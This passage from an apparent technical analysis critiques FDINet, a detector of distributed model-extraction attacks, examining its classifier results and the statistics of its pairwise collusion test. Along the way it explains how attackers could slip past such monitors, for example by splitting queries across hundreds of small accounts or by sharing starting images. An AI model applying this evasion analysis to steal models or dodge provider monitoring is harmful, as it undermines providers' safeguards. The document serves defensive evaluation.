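Larger batches did not always help FDINet. Its detection rate for JBA and T-RND stayed around 90%. If all of an attack's queries looked equally suspicious, a batch of 500 would be nearly certain either to trigger an alarm or to escape one. Some stretches of these attacks therefore seem to pass as ordinary traffic, perhaps the early ones, which stay close to the real images the attacks start from. This hardly matters against a lone attacker, because a provider that blocks at the first alarm gets 100 chances in 50,000 queries, even with batches of 500.

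### The overlap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10

At 50 queries, FDINet's lowest detection rates were 80% for Knockoff and 82% for ActiveThief, both on CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues attribute these rates to an overlap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the dataset both attacks drew their queries from. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) explains that CINIC-10 combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. It has three equal splits of 90,000 images, each with 20,000 from CIFAR-10. About 22% of the queries in a random CINIC-10 batch are therefore CIFAR-10 images, many of them probably from the victim's own training set, and the features of those images could not reveal the attacker.

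The overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the classifier labelled every CIFAR-10 image as benign, a typical batch would exceed the threshold of 0.47 as long as the classifier flagged just over 60% of the ImageNet photographs. In the batches that FDINet missed, the classifier must therefore usually have labelled about 40% or more of those photographs as benign too. Natural pictures of the same subjects resemble the training data even when they are not copies of it.

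The overlap may also have affected the classifier's training. Its auxiliary images came from the CINIC-10 test split, which contains the entire CIFAR-10 test set and 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Unless Yao and colleagues removed the duplicates, those 10,000 images appeared in training with both labels. If the simulated benign clients sent CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier had also learned to label those images as extraction. This might be why CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which FDINet flagged more than 0.3% of benign batches.

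### A later re-test

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested FDINet on CIFAR-10 against two other generator-based attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE. The test scored 200 queries from each attack and 200 ordinary images individually. FDINet labelled 53% of the ordinary images as extraction, compared with 55% of MAZE queries and 100% of DisGUIDE queries.

Averaging over a batch makes the 53% false-alarm rate less of a problem, since a batch score would easily separate 53% from 100%. But averaging can do little against MAZE, whose queries were labelled as extraction almost exactly as often as ordinary ones. Ranking queries by suspicion instead of using a fixed cut-off did not help either, because a random MAZE query ranked above a random ordinary one 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

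Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition only once and were proposing a rival detector, so their test does not settle how well FDINet works. But it gives reason to doubt that the near-perfect results for DFME and DaST generalize. Generated images need not have unusual features, and a generator may produce queries that are very useful for training the surrogate but stay close to the anchors.

They also divided the queries among 100 clients. PRADA's detection rate again fell to zero, but FDINet's hardly changed because FDINet, like VarDetect, compares each query with training data.

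### Model features or text embeddings

Only a defender with access to the victim model's internal features and training data can use FDINet. A company that runs its own classifier has both, but a cloud host running a customer's model may not have the training data.

All of FDINet's tests used image classifiers. Yao and colleagues expected the method to transfer to language models and left that to future work. The transfer is not straightforward, because the FDI selects anchors by predicted class, and a chatbot's free-form answer does not belong to a fixed class. Someone would first have to decide what a typical training example is for a given prompt.

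The language-model studies of 2026 used sentence embeddings from separate, publicly available encoders, so they needed neither model features nor training data. Liu and colleagues compared five encoders on windows of 1,500 queries. Depending on the encoder, their detector flagged 0.3% to 1.7% of benign windows. It also flagged 90% to 94% of windows with attack queries, averaged over different shares of attack traffic. The encoder mattered more when only 5% of the queries came from an attack, and detection then ranged from 52% to 72%.

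Two older image-based methods, PRADA and SEAT, could not tell attackers from benign users on text prompts. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA in its original form, it flagged 52% of benign users' query streams and 49% of attackers'. SEAT flagged 14% and 15%, respectively. A provider therefore cannot assume that a similarity measure developed for images will work on prompts.

Khilar used the MiniLM encoder to build a fingerprint of each account's topics, then repeated the main tests with another encoder, E5-small-v2. Undisguised campaigns were easy to detect with both. However, E5-small-v2 was initialised from MiniLM, so the two may miss the same differences between topics, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation.

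The FDI measures how unusual a query is for one particular victim model, while an embedding mostly captures what a prompt is about. Khilar found that coordinated mathematics questions stood out whether people or a model had written them. An embedding might therefore group two honest customers who ask about the same subject, while the FDI might group two customers whose photographs differ from the training data in similar ways. Khilar lists victim-model features among the options not yet tested, so we don't know whether they would improve detection on language-model traffic.

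### Removing ordinary clients first

FDINet treats similar FDI vectors as a sign of collusion, but two honest clients who both send ordinary photographs will also have similar vectors. Before testing any pair, FDINet uses the binary classifier to remove clients that look benign. Yao and colleagues present this step as a way to save time, and it does, because 100 clients form 4,950 pairs while 20 suspects form only 190. More importantly, it keeps the provider from accusing honest clients of collusion merely because they behave alike.

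The pairwise test only compares clients that the classifier has flagged, so it misses colluders that the classifier misses. If the classifier flags each colluder with 80% probability, independently of the others, both members of a colluding pair will reach the test only 64% of the time. Accounts with very few queries are also a problem, as they are for PRADA. If the provider scored clients on six queries instead of 50 and kept the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.47, about a third of honest clients would go on to the pairwise test. This assumes that the classifier mislabels 34.6% of honest queries and that its errors are independent.

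## The pairwise test and what its result means

FDINet's classifier gives the provider a list of suspicious clients. Yao and colleagues then compare these clients in pairs using an ordinary t test, and they count a pair as colluding when the test detects no difference between them.

### The procedure

Call the two clients $u$ and $v$. The provider takes $n$ batches of $b$ queries from each client's history and computes an FDI vector for every query, which gives two sets of vectors, $\mathcal{I}_u$ and $\mathcal{I}_v$. In the experiments, $n$ was 100 and $b$ was 500, so each client supplied 50,000 queries. The null and alternative hypotheses are

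$$H_0:\ \mu_u=\mu_v \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_a:\ \mu_u\neq\mu_v,$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$ are the mean FDI of the sources from which the two clients draw their queries. The test statistic has the same form as in the earlier example with two clients' scores:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_u-\bar{x}_v}{s_p\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_u|}+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_v|}}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_u$ and $\bar{x}_v$ are the means of the two samples, $|\mathcal{I}_u|$ and $|\mathcal{I}_v|$ are the numbers of queries, and $s_p$ measures how much the queries vary within a client. The provider converts $t$ to a p-value and compares it with a threshold $\tau_2$, usually 0.05. If the p-value is lower, the provider rejects $H_0$ and concludes that the clients are not colluding. If it is higher, Yao and colleagues "accept" $H_0$ and conclude that the clients are colluding.

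They call $s_p$ the variance, but the formula only makes sense if it is the pooled standard deviation. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives it as

$$s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(|\mathcal{I}_u|-1)s_u^2+(|\mathcal{I}_v|-1)s_v^2}{|\mathcal{I}_u|+|\mathcal{I}_v|-2}},$$

with $s_u$ and $s_v$ the standard deviations of the two clients' queries. If the provider used a variance instead, multiplying every distance by ten would divide $t$ by ten, and the verdict would depend on the unit of measurement. This is almost certainly a slip in the wording. Pooling also assumes that both clients' queries vary equally. That matters little when both samples are the same size, as in FDINet, but Lakens recommends Welch's version of the test, which drops the assumption, when the sizes differ.

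### From vectors to a single number

A larger gap is that Yao and colleagues do not explain how they get from FDI vectors, which have 100 or 500 entries, to the single number $t$. The possible methods can lead to different verdicts.

The simplest method averages the entries of each vector, so that every query contributes one number. This discards the pattern of distances. In the toy model with anchors at $(0,0)$ and $(3,0)$, a query with features $(3,4)$ has the FDI vector $(5,4)$, and a query with features $(0,4)$ has the vector $(4,5)$. Both vectors average 4.5, so a client that sent only queries of the first kind would have the same mean as a client that sent only queries of the second. Layers with large feature values would also dominate the average.

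If the provider instead counted every distance as a separate observation, 50,000 queries would become 25 million observations, but these would not be independent. The distances from one query to 100 anchors of the same class tend to rise and fall together. If they were perfectly correlated, the calculated standard error would be about 22 times too small, and the test would show "significant" differences almost everywhere.

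A third possibility is to run one t test for each entry, which some statistical software does by default when it receives two tables of vectors. The provider then has 500 p-values and needs a rule for combining them. Two colluders with equal means would have p-values below 0.05 on 25 of the 500 entries on average, so a single low p-value would not be enough to rule out collusion. Multivariate tests such as Hotelling's $T^2$ handle whole vectors, but Yao and colleagues' paper gives a different formula.

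Checking the code might settle the question, but Schwarzer and colleagues describe methods like FDINet as often "not publicly available". When they re-tested FDINet for *FlowGuard*, they did not include the pairwise test. The formula at least works as written if each query gives one averaged number, and the problems with the decision rule are easiest to see in that case.

### What the 5% level controls

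FDINet's null hypothesis is that two clients' queries have equal means, as expected of colluders. When two colluders' queries do have exactly equal means, the test still rejects this hypothesis 5% of the time, and the provider wrongly clears them. The 5% level doesn't limit how often the provider accuses unrelated clients.

This 5% is the same for 50 queries as for 50,000. If the provider lowers $\tau_2$ to 0.01, it will clear only 1% of such colluders. But this also makes accusations easier, because any pair with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 now counts as colluding too. A lower threshold is normally the more cautious choice because it requires stronger evidence.

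Every pair of clients that reaches the test is in effect treated as colluding until the data show a difference. An honest pair can be cleared only if it has sent enough queries for the test to detect one.

### When clients have sent few queries

Suppose two unrelated clients have sent 50 queries each, and their true means differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference is

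$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}}=0.2$$

standard deviations, so the true gap is exactly one standard error. To reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, the observed gap must be nearly two standard errors. That happens about 17% of the time. In the other 83%, the p-value is above 0.05 and the provider declares two unrelated clients to be colluding. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises that figure to 94%.

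The test gives a p-value above 0.05 for 95% of colluding pairs with equal means, but also for almost as large a share of unrelated pairs, so this result is weak evidence of collusion. A provider who had thought there was a 10% chance that a pair was colluding should raise that to only about 11%.

Researchers often treat a high p-value as proof that there is no difference. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. When a pairwise test is used to detect collusion, the same mistake can lead to a false accusation against two clients.

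This problem hardly arises in FDINet's experiments. With 50,000 queries per client, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two unrelated clients gives a $t$ of about 32, so the provider almost always concludes that they are not colluding. But a lone attacker in the single-client experiments also sent 50,000 queries in total, so these colluders had not reduced the number of queries per account. If an attacker divided 50,000 queries among 400 accounts, each would send 125. With so few queries, the test would label 65% of unrelated pairs with a gap of 0.2 as colluding. It would label the true colluders that way too, but the provider could not tell them apart from these unrelated pairs.

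New customers are in the same position. An account with 50 queries is still hard to judge when the other account has 50,000, because the standard error depends mostly on the smaller sample. It is 0.2 standard deviations when both accounts have 50 queries, and falls only to 0.14 when one of them has 50,000.

### When clients have sent many queries

Suppose two colluders have sent 50,000 queries each, and their true means differ by 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.0063, so this tiny gap is 3.2 standard errors. The test rejects the null hypothesis 88.5% of the time, and when it does, the provider clears the colluders.

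A gap that small could easily arise from how the attacker divides the work. Suppose the victim model's "truck" images average one standard deviation higher in FDI than other classes. If trucks make up 11% of one colluder's queries and 9% of the other's, the means differ by 0.02 standard deviations. In a JBA attack, each round alters the images again, so an account that sends the early rounds will probably have a lower average FDI than one that sends the late rounds. An attacker who chooses queries in batches, as in ActiveThief, also changes the mix of queries as the surrogate improves.

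Assigning the queries at random or in turn avoids most of these differences. Yao and colleagues report high p-values for clients running the same attack, which suggests that their simulated colluders received very similar shares of the queries. The rule can therefore work well in the laboratory, where samples are enormous, queries are evenly divided and the means of unrelated clients are far apart, but a provider cannot count on any of these conditions.

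Both problems arise because the test checks whether the difference is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm this without sampling the entire population. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) recommends using an equivalence test instead to establish similarity.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite presumption. The provider chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would make two clients too dissimilar to be suspicious, and tests

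$$H_0:\ |\mu_u-\mu_v|\geq\Delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |\mu_u-\mu_v|<\Delta.$$

The null hypothesis now describes clients that differ, and the provider treats a pair as similar only if the data count strongly against it. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Write $D=\bar{x}_u-\bar{x}_v$ for the observed difference and $SE$ for its standard error, the denominator of the original $t$ statistic. The two statistics are

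$$t_L=\frac{D+\Delta}{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U=\frac{D-\Delta}{SE}.$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence that the true difference is above $-\Delta$, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence that it is below $\Delta$. The provider declares the clients equivalent only if both are statistically significant. For large samples at the 5% level, this means $t_L\geq1.645$ and $t_U\leq-1.645$. Equivalently, as Lakens notes, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

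Running two tests normally requires a stricter threshold for each. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), TOST needs no such correction, because the true difference cannot be both below $-\Delta$ and above $\Delta$. At most one of the two null hypotheses is therefore true, so at most one of the tests can wrongly reject a true null hypothesis.

With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, 50 queries per client are too few for the provider to declare the earlier pair similar, whatever their observed means. Even if the means were identical, $t_L$ would be $0.1/0.2=0.5$ and $t_U$ would be $-0.5$, far short of the required values. With 50,000 queries each and an observed gap of 0.02, $t_L$ is about 19 and $t_U$ about $-13$, so the provider declares the pair similar despite the statistically significant difference.

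The table gives the probability that each rule labels a pair as colluding or similar, if queries are independent and roughly normal. Gaps are in standard deviations, and the equivalence test uses a margin of 0.1.

| Queries per client | True gap | FDINet's rule | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 83% | 0% |
| 1,713 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1,713 | 0.1 | 17% | 5% |
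| 50,000 | 0.02 | 11.5% | over 99% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | under 1% | under 1% |

The 5% level now limits the error that harms customers. If the true gap equals the margin, the provider wrongly declares the clients similar 5% of the time, and less often if the gap is larger. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018) applies equivalence testing to passenger-counting devices and explicitly assigns one error rate to the device's user and the other to its manufacturer. A provider could likewise assign one error rate to its customers and the other to itself.

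Lakens also suggests running the ordinary test and the equivalence test together, which gives four possible results. Two clients can be similar, different, both, or undetermined. They are both when the difference is real but trivial, as with the colluders who sent 50,000 queries each. They are undetermined when the data show neither a difference nor a similarity, which would be the result for almost every pair with 50 queries. FDINet's rule has no undetermined category and counts all of these pairs as colluding.

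An equivalence test does not make small accounts any easier to judge. For two clients with exactly equal means, Lakens gives the number of queries each must send as approximately

$$m=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is in standard deviations, $1-\beta$ is the desired power, and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. At the 5% level and 80% power, a margin of 0.1 requires 1,713 queries from each client and a margin of 0.2 requires 429. Halving the margin quadruples the number of queries. The colluders that Khilar simulated sent about 33 queries a week each, so a provider would have to wait a year to compare two of them with a margin of 0.1.

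Liu and Gandy note that TOST often has low power, and statisticians have proposed refinements. Lakens thinks their small gain does not justify the added complexity. For accounts with a few dozen queries, the choice between these tests matters much less than the shortage of data. Liu and Gandy also developed equivalence tests for whole distributions, which would detect differences that leave the mean unchanged.

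### Choosing the margin

The conclusion now depends on $\Delta$, which cannot be chosen on statistical grounds alone. Other fields base it on practical consequences. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to report feeling "slightly better" rather than the same at a change of 9 millimetres. According to Lakens, drug regulators often treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant.

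To detect collusion, the margin should separate the gaps typical of colluders from those typical of unrelated clients, and a provider can measure both. It can run extraction attacks against its own model, divide the queries among test accounts in several ways, and record the gaps between those accounts. It can also record the gaps between pairs of ordinary customers, preferably those the classifier has wrongly flagged, because they are the ones who would reach the pairwise test.

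Suppose 95% of the pairs of test accounts have gaps in mean FDI below 0.04 standard deviations, and only 1% of the pairs of ordinary customers have gaps below 0.08. The provider could then set the margin between these values, at 0.06. If two colluders had equal means, the test would need about 4,800 queries from each to reach 80% power. If their true gap were 0.04, it would need about 31,000 from each, because it would have to distinguish 0.04 from 0.06. If the two sets of gaps overlapped heavily, no margin would separate them, which would show that the mean FDI is the wrong thing to compare.

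Khilar's experience with detection thresholds suggests two precautions. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks, against a target of 1%, so Khilar recalculated them from recent weeks as traffic changed. He also kept each past week's traffic intact, because shuffling accounts or queries would have erased the real similarities between ordinary users. A provider choosing $\Delta$ should likewise use real pairs of customers from the same period, not artificial clients assembled from everyone's queries.

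Some common advice about margins would be harmful here. When there is no theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample has enough power to detect, and Liu and Gandy propose a similar rule for some of their tests. This makes sense for a researcher with a fixed budget. But for two clients with about 50 queries each, the rule would give a margin of about 0.6 standard deviations, and the provider would end up applying the loosest definition of similarity to the accounts with the fewest queries.

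The result also depends on the margin's unit. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes between testing a mean in its original units and testing it relative to the standard deviation. If the provider divides by the standard deviation of the pair it is testing, clients with more varied queries can have a larger raw gap and still count as similar. An attacker could also influence the result by changing how varied the queries are. It is safer to set the margin in FDI units or to use a fixed standard deviation from past benign traffic. The provider should also fix the margin before looking at the pair, since otherwise it could widen the margin until the accusation succeeded. Ordinary TOST does not protect against this, but the 2026 paper works out tests for margins chosen afterwards.

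Researchers have already used TOST in security. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on information leaking from cryptographic code, describes it as a way to show that two distributions are equivalent. The paper lists one limitation: TOST does not declare equivalence when the difference is close to the margin, though engineers expect such cases to pass. A provider deciding whether to suspend a customer has reason to want that caution.

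### Queries that depend on one another

Both the original test and TOST divide by a standard error calculated as if queries were independent. JBA and T-RND queries are not independent, because they all derive from a small batch of starting images. A JBA attack that has grown from 100 images to 6,400 consists of 100 families of 64, and the members of a family are likely to have similar FDI values.

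The usual correction multiplies the variance of the mean by

$$1+(k-1)\rho,$$

where $k$ is the size of each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of its members. With $k=64$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 7.3. The 6,400 queries then carry about as much information as 877 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.7 times the calculated one.

Suppose two colluders run the same attack from separate sets of starting images, and the sources of those images have equal means. With the calculated standard error 2.7 times too small, FDINet's rule would clear them about 47% of the time instead of 5%. If the colluders instead share the starting images and divide every family equally, any peculiarity of a starting image affects both clients and cancels out in the comparison. The calculated standard error is then slightly too large, and the rule would clear them about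 4% of the time. The chance of detecting the same attack, with the same number of queries, can therefore vary widely with how the attacker distributes the images.

Honest clients also send dependent queries, for example when a script fills in one template a thousand times. Under FDINet's rule, understating the standard error favours these clients, because the provider is more likely to find a difference and clear them. Under an equivalence test, the same mistake makes the provider too likely to accuse them. If the true gap between two honest clients equalled the margin and their standard error were understated by the same factor of 2.7, the provider would declare them similar 27% of the time instead of 5%.

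The provider can reduce the problem by grouping related queries and treating each group's average FDI as one observation. It does not know which images an attacker started from, but it can group near-copies or queries sent in one session. The drawback is a smaller sample, since a JBA client with 6,400 queries from 100 starting images would supply only 100 observations. By the formula above, the provider would then need a margin of at least about 0.4 standard deviations for 80% power.

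### Similar clients who are not colluding

Even a perfect equivalence test, with ample independent data, would establish only that two clients' queries have nearly the same mean FDI. Yao and colleagues found that FDINet could not reliably separate clients running Knockoff from clients running ActiveThief, because both attacks drew their queries from the same dataset. The test detects a common source of queries, and common control is only one explanation for it. In a real service, two unrelated attackers could have downloaded the same photographs.

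Honest clients can have a common source too. Khilar gives the example of hundreds of students working on the same problems before a homework deadline. FDINet's classifier should remove most ordinary clients first, but its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly flags one hospital because its scanner produces unusual images, it will probably also flag another hospital with the same scanner, and the pairwise test will then find the two similar.

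Khilar proves that better statistics cannot remove this problem if an honest group behaves exactly like the colluders. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks. A monitor that detects the colluders with probability $P$ must also flag the honest group with probability $P$, since nothing in the queries distinguishes them. It therefore raises a false alarm in at least a fraction $\pi P$ of weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

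$$P\leq\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If the provider tolerates a 1% false-alarm rate and an honest lookalike group appears in one week out of ten, the provider can detect the colluders at most 10% of the time. If such groups appear in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%. More queries do not raise this limit. It applies only to exact lookalikes, and it is uninformative if they are rarer than the tolerated false alarms. A provider can avoid this limit by measuring something that differs between colluders and honest groups, such as another property of the queries or, where available, evidence such as payment records.

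## How accurately colluding pairs are identified

Experiments are needed to measure how often the pairwise test accuses honest clients or clears colluders. Yao and colleagues tested FDINet on a simulated platform and reported accuracy above 91% for all six attacks. That figure can mean two different things, and neither meaning shows how many honest clients FDINet would accuse.

### The experiment with 100 clients

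The platform had 100 clients, each with 50,000 queries. Between 2 and 20 of them were colluders running the same attack. FDINet applied its classifier and then the t test. Yao and colleagues scored the verdicts by what they call colluding detection accuracy (CDAcc), which stayed high as the number of colluders grew. They presumably simulated one attack at a time, since six attacks with 20 colluders each would have required 120 clients.

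The total number of queries rose from 100,000 with two colluders to a million with twenty, so the steady accuracy doesn't show what happens when an attacker splits a fixed number of queries among more accounts.

Khilar analyses that case for a different measure of similarity, the structure factor. It is about 1 for queries scattered independently over the usual topics and higher for queries concentrated in one area. If an attacker splits a campaign with structure factor $\bar{S}$ at random among $K$ accounts, the signal linking any two of them is

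$$\frac{\bar{S}-1}{K}.$$

In a controlled study with image queries, Khilar's attacks had structure factors between 26 and 30. At a structure factor of 28, the signal in each pair is 1.35 with 20 colluders and 0.07 with 400. Adding up all the pairs recovers nearly all of the signal, but as the number of colluders grows, testing one pair at a time will eventually fail to detect it. The formula behind these figures does not apply directly to FDINet's t test, which compares means, but it is a reason not to assume that results for 20 large accounts hold for hundreds of small ones.

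### The matrix of p-values

Yao and colleagues also compared the attacks with one another by running the t test between clients and arranging the average p-values in a matrix. The values were high on the diagonal, where both clients ran the same attack. Of the 15 pairs of different attacks that the six attacks form, they single out only Knockoff with ActiveThief as a failure. Those two attacks drew on the same images.

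ActiveThief is supposed to differ from Knockoff in which images it picks from a collection. The t test could not reliably detect that difference even with 50,000 queries per client, so the source of the images apparently affects the mean FDI much more than the selection method does. Confusing the two attacks probably did not lower the reported CDAcc, because they would never have been on the simulated platform together.

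Averages of p-values are hard to interpret. If nine comparisons give a p-value of 0.001 and a tenth gives 0.6, the average is 0.061. That is above FDINet's threshold of 0.05, even though nine of the ten comparisons showed a clear difference. For two clients with exactly equal means, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The share of comparisons above 0.05 would have been more useful, because it is the rate at which FDINet would classify the pairs as colluding.

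### Two readings of CDAcc

CDAcc is the percentage of correct verdicts among the pairs that $N$ clients can form:

$$\text{CDAcc}=100\times\frac{\text{pairs judged correctly}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

The meaning of CDAcc depends on who the $N$ clients are. In their definition of a distributed attack, Yao and colleagues use $M$ for the number of clients on the platform and $N$ for the number that the attacker controls. If $N$ has the same meaning in CDAcc, the measure covers only colluders.

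Every pair is then a colluding pair, so CDAcc is recall, the share of colluding pairs that FDINet finds. False accusations cannot lower it, and a rule that accused everyone would score 100%. At the 0.05 level, the t test is designed to find no significant difference in about 95% of pairs with equal means, and FDINet classes those pairs as colluding. A score of 91% would be slightly below the rate expected for colluders who divide their queries evenly.

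If this reading is right, and if colluders that the first stage fails to flag count as misses, the classifier must also have judged clients on more than one batch. In the single-client tests, FDINet flagged at most 95% of JBA batches of 500 queries on any dataset. If it had judged each client independently on a single batch, both members of a colluding pair would have reached the t test at most about 90% of the time.

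Counting pairs overstates the evidence because pairs share clients. Twenty colluders form 190 pairs, and each colluder belongs to 19 of them, so if one has an unusual sample and matches nobody, recall drops from 100% to 90%. Two colluders form only one pair, so recall in each run is either 0% or 100%, and a figure such as 91% must be an average over many runs.

Still, a provider could easily recognise a colluding group with 91% recall, because a colluder with 19 partners would match about 17 of them. But recall doesn't measure how many honest clients would be included in the group too.

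On the other reading, $N$ covers all 100 clients and there are 4,950 pairs. Almost none of them are colluding pairs, so a rule that never accuses anyone does extremely well:

| Colluders | Colluding pairs | Score of a rule that never accuses anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 45 | 99.1% |
| 20 | 190 | 96.2% |

A score of 91% would mean about 445 misclassified pairs, which is worse than flagging no pairs at all. With 20 colluders, FDINet might have found all 190 colluding pairs and wrongly flagged 445 others, or it might have found none and wrongly flagged 255. Even in the better case, only 30% of the flagged pairs would be correctly flagged. With two colluders, at most one in about 446 would be correctly flagged.

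The colluders-only reading is more plausible. It fits the notation, and if no honest clients had reached the t test, a score calculated over all 100 clients would have been at least 96.2%, making "over 91%" an oddly low headline figure.

### How much the classifier contributed

With 2 to 20 colluders, the platform had 80 to 98 honest clients. At 50,000 queries each, 80 clients would send four million queries, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the honest clients in that task must have sent many of the same images. If they drew their images at random from one collection, their mean FDIs were equal apart from sampling error, which is the condition FDINet's pairwise rule uses to identify collusion. Without the classifier, the t test would then have flagged as colluding about 95% of the 3,160 pairs that 80 honest clients form, or roughly 3,000 pairs.

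In the single-client tests, the classifier flagged no benign batches of 500 queries on any of the four datasets. If it did as well here, it removed all the honest clients and only colluders reached the t test. A provider could then have scored 100% on the remaining pairs by accusing every client left, and using the t test could only have lowered that score.

This is why the experiment provides so little evidence about the pairwise test. The test is useful when the suspects include clients who are not working together, such as two independent attackers or honest customers whom the classifier wrongly flagged. The only comparison that failed, Knockoff with ActiveThief, is the closest to this situation.

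### Figures that would settle the matter

A better evaluation would report precision (the share of accused pairs that are colluding), recall, and the number of honest clients accused. The last figure is needed because precision and recall can both be high even when many honest clients are wrongly accused.

For example, suppose a platform has 20 colluders and 80 honest clients, and the classifier flags every colluder and five honest clients. These 25 suspects form 190 colluding pairs and 110 other pairs. If the pairwise test matches 95% of the colluding pairs and 10% of the others, it makes about 180 correct matches and 11 false ones. Precision is 94%, recall is 95%, and accuracy over all 4,950 pairs on the platform is 99.6%. But each honest suspect is compared with 24 others and, if errors are independent, has a 92% chance of at least one false match. The provider would probably accuse four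 or five of its 80 honest clients, or nearly 6% of them.

If only two of the seven suspects are colluding, just one of the 21 possible pairs is a colluding pair. At the same error rates, the test now wrongly flags about two pairs for each one it flags correctly, because there are fewer colluding pairs to find.

Khilar measured precision per account for a different monitor, which looks for groups of accounts with related topics. In windows of 64 to 252 accounts, 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552 account-weeks, precision was between 54% and 73%. For a large provider, Khilar assumes 100,000 accounts, of which 50 colluders would be 0.05%. Extrapolating from the measured false-alarm rate, Khilar expects the monitor to flag about 160 benign accounts a week at that size. If it also flagged all 50 colluders, they would make up about 24% of the flagged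 accounts.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated FDINet's 100-client experiment. The *FlowGuard* re-test covered only the classifier. Khilar cites FDINet as related work but used other methods as baselines, and Schwarzer and colleagues used PRADA to represent existing defences in their study of distributed attacks.

The open-source framework CerberusAI would make a replication easier. It simulates hundreds of clients, accepts new defences as modules, and reports precision and recall. However, its clients take turns sending queries, so colluders get nearly identical shares, which favours the pairwise test. A fair replication would also divide the queries unevenly, vary the number per account, and include several unrelated attackers and a varied set of honest customers.

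### The number of pairs

A platform with $M$ clients has $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so ten times as many clients means about a hundred times as many pairs. A group of 50 colluders always forms 1,225 pairs. In the table, the test finds all of them and wrongly matches one in a million of the other pairs.

| Clients | Pairs | False pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | under 0.01 | over 99.9% |
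| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 50 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5,000 | 20% |

An experiment with 100 clients is too small to detect an error rate of one in a million, but at 100,000 clients that rate produces about 5,000 false pairs, four for every true one. If the false pairs were scattered at random, about 9,500 clients would have at least one false match. They could also come from a single group of about 100 honest clients who all resemble one another, since 100 clients form 4,950 pairs. The provider should therefore count accused clients as well as accused pairs.

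Running the classifier first greatly reduces the number of false matches. The single-client tests produced no false alarms in what appear to be 100 benign batches of 500 queries, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of 100,000 honest clients, the provider would have 3,000 honest suspects. They form about 4.5 million pairs, compared with 5 billion for all the honest clients. At one false match per million pairs, only four or five of the suspect pairs would be wrongly matched.

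### Why a stricter level backfires

One in a million is a very optimistic error rate for FDINet's rule. Suppose that the provider compares a single average FDI per client, and that the true averages of honest clients are normally distributed with a standard deviation half as large as that of individual queries. Some unrelated clients will then have almost the same average by coincidence, and FDINet will flag them as colluding. The standard deviation here is invented, but any realistic spread causes the same problem.

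With 50,000 queries per client, the rule flags 1.4% of unrelated pairs as colluding at the usual 0.05 significance level. Each honest suspect would match about 42 others, so the pairwise test would flag nearly all 3,000 honest suspects. If the provider tested all 100,000 clients, it would flag 70 million unrelated pairs.

Statisticians normally account for a large number of tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a provider with 5 billion pairs would lower the level from 0.05 to $10^{-11}$. Under FDINet's rule, however, a lower significance level leads to more accusations.

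| Significance level | Colluding pairs with equal means cleared | Unrelated pairs accused | False pairs among 100,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.4% | 70 million |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.8% | 92 million |
| $10^{-11}$ | almost none | 4.9% | 243 million |

The correction reduces only the number of colluders wrongly cleared, and it more than triples the number of false accusations. Raising the significance level would reduce false accusations but clear more colluders. At a level of 0.5, the test would clear half of all colluding pairs with equal means and still accuse about 0.5% of unrelated pairs.

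### Corrections under an equivalence test

Under an equivalence test, a wrongful rejection is a false accusation, so the usual corrections for multiple testing limit false accusations. With the Bonferroni correction, the provider has at most a 5% chance of accusing even one pair whose true gap is as large as the margin, however many pairs it tests. This holds even though the tests are not independent, since each client takes part in thousands of them.

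The number of queries needed per client grows slowly with the number of pairs tested. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, correcting for 4,950 pairs raises the earlier figure of 1,713 queries per client to about 6,100, and correcting for 5 billion pairs, about a million times as many, raises it to about 12,800.

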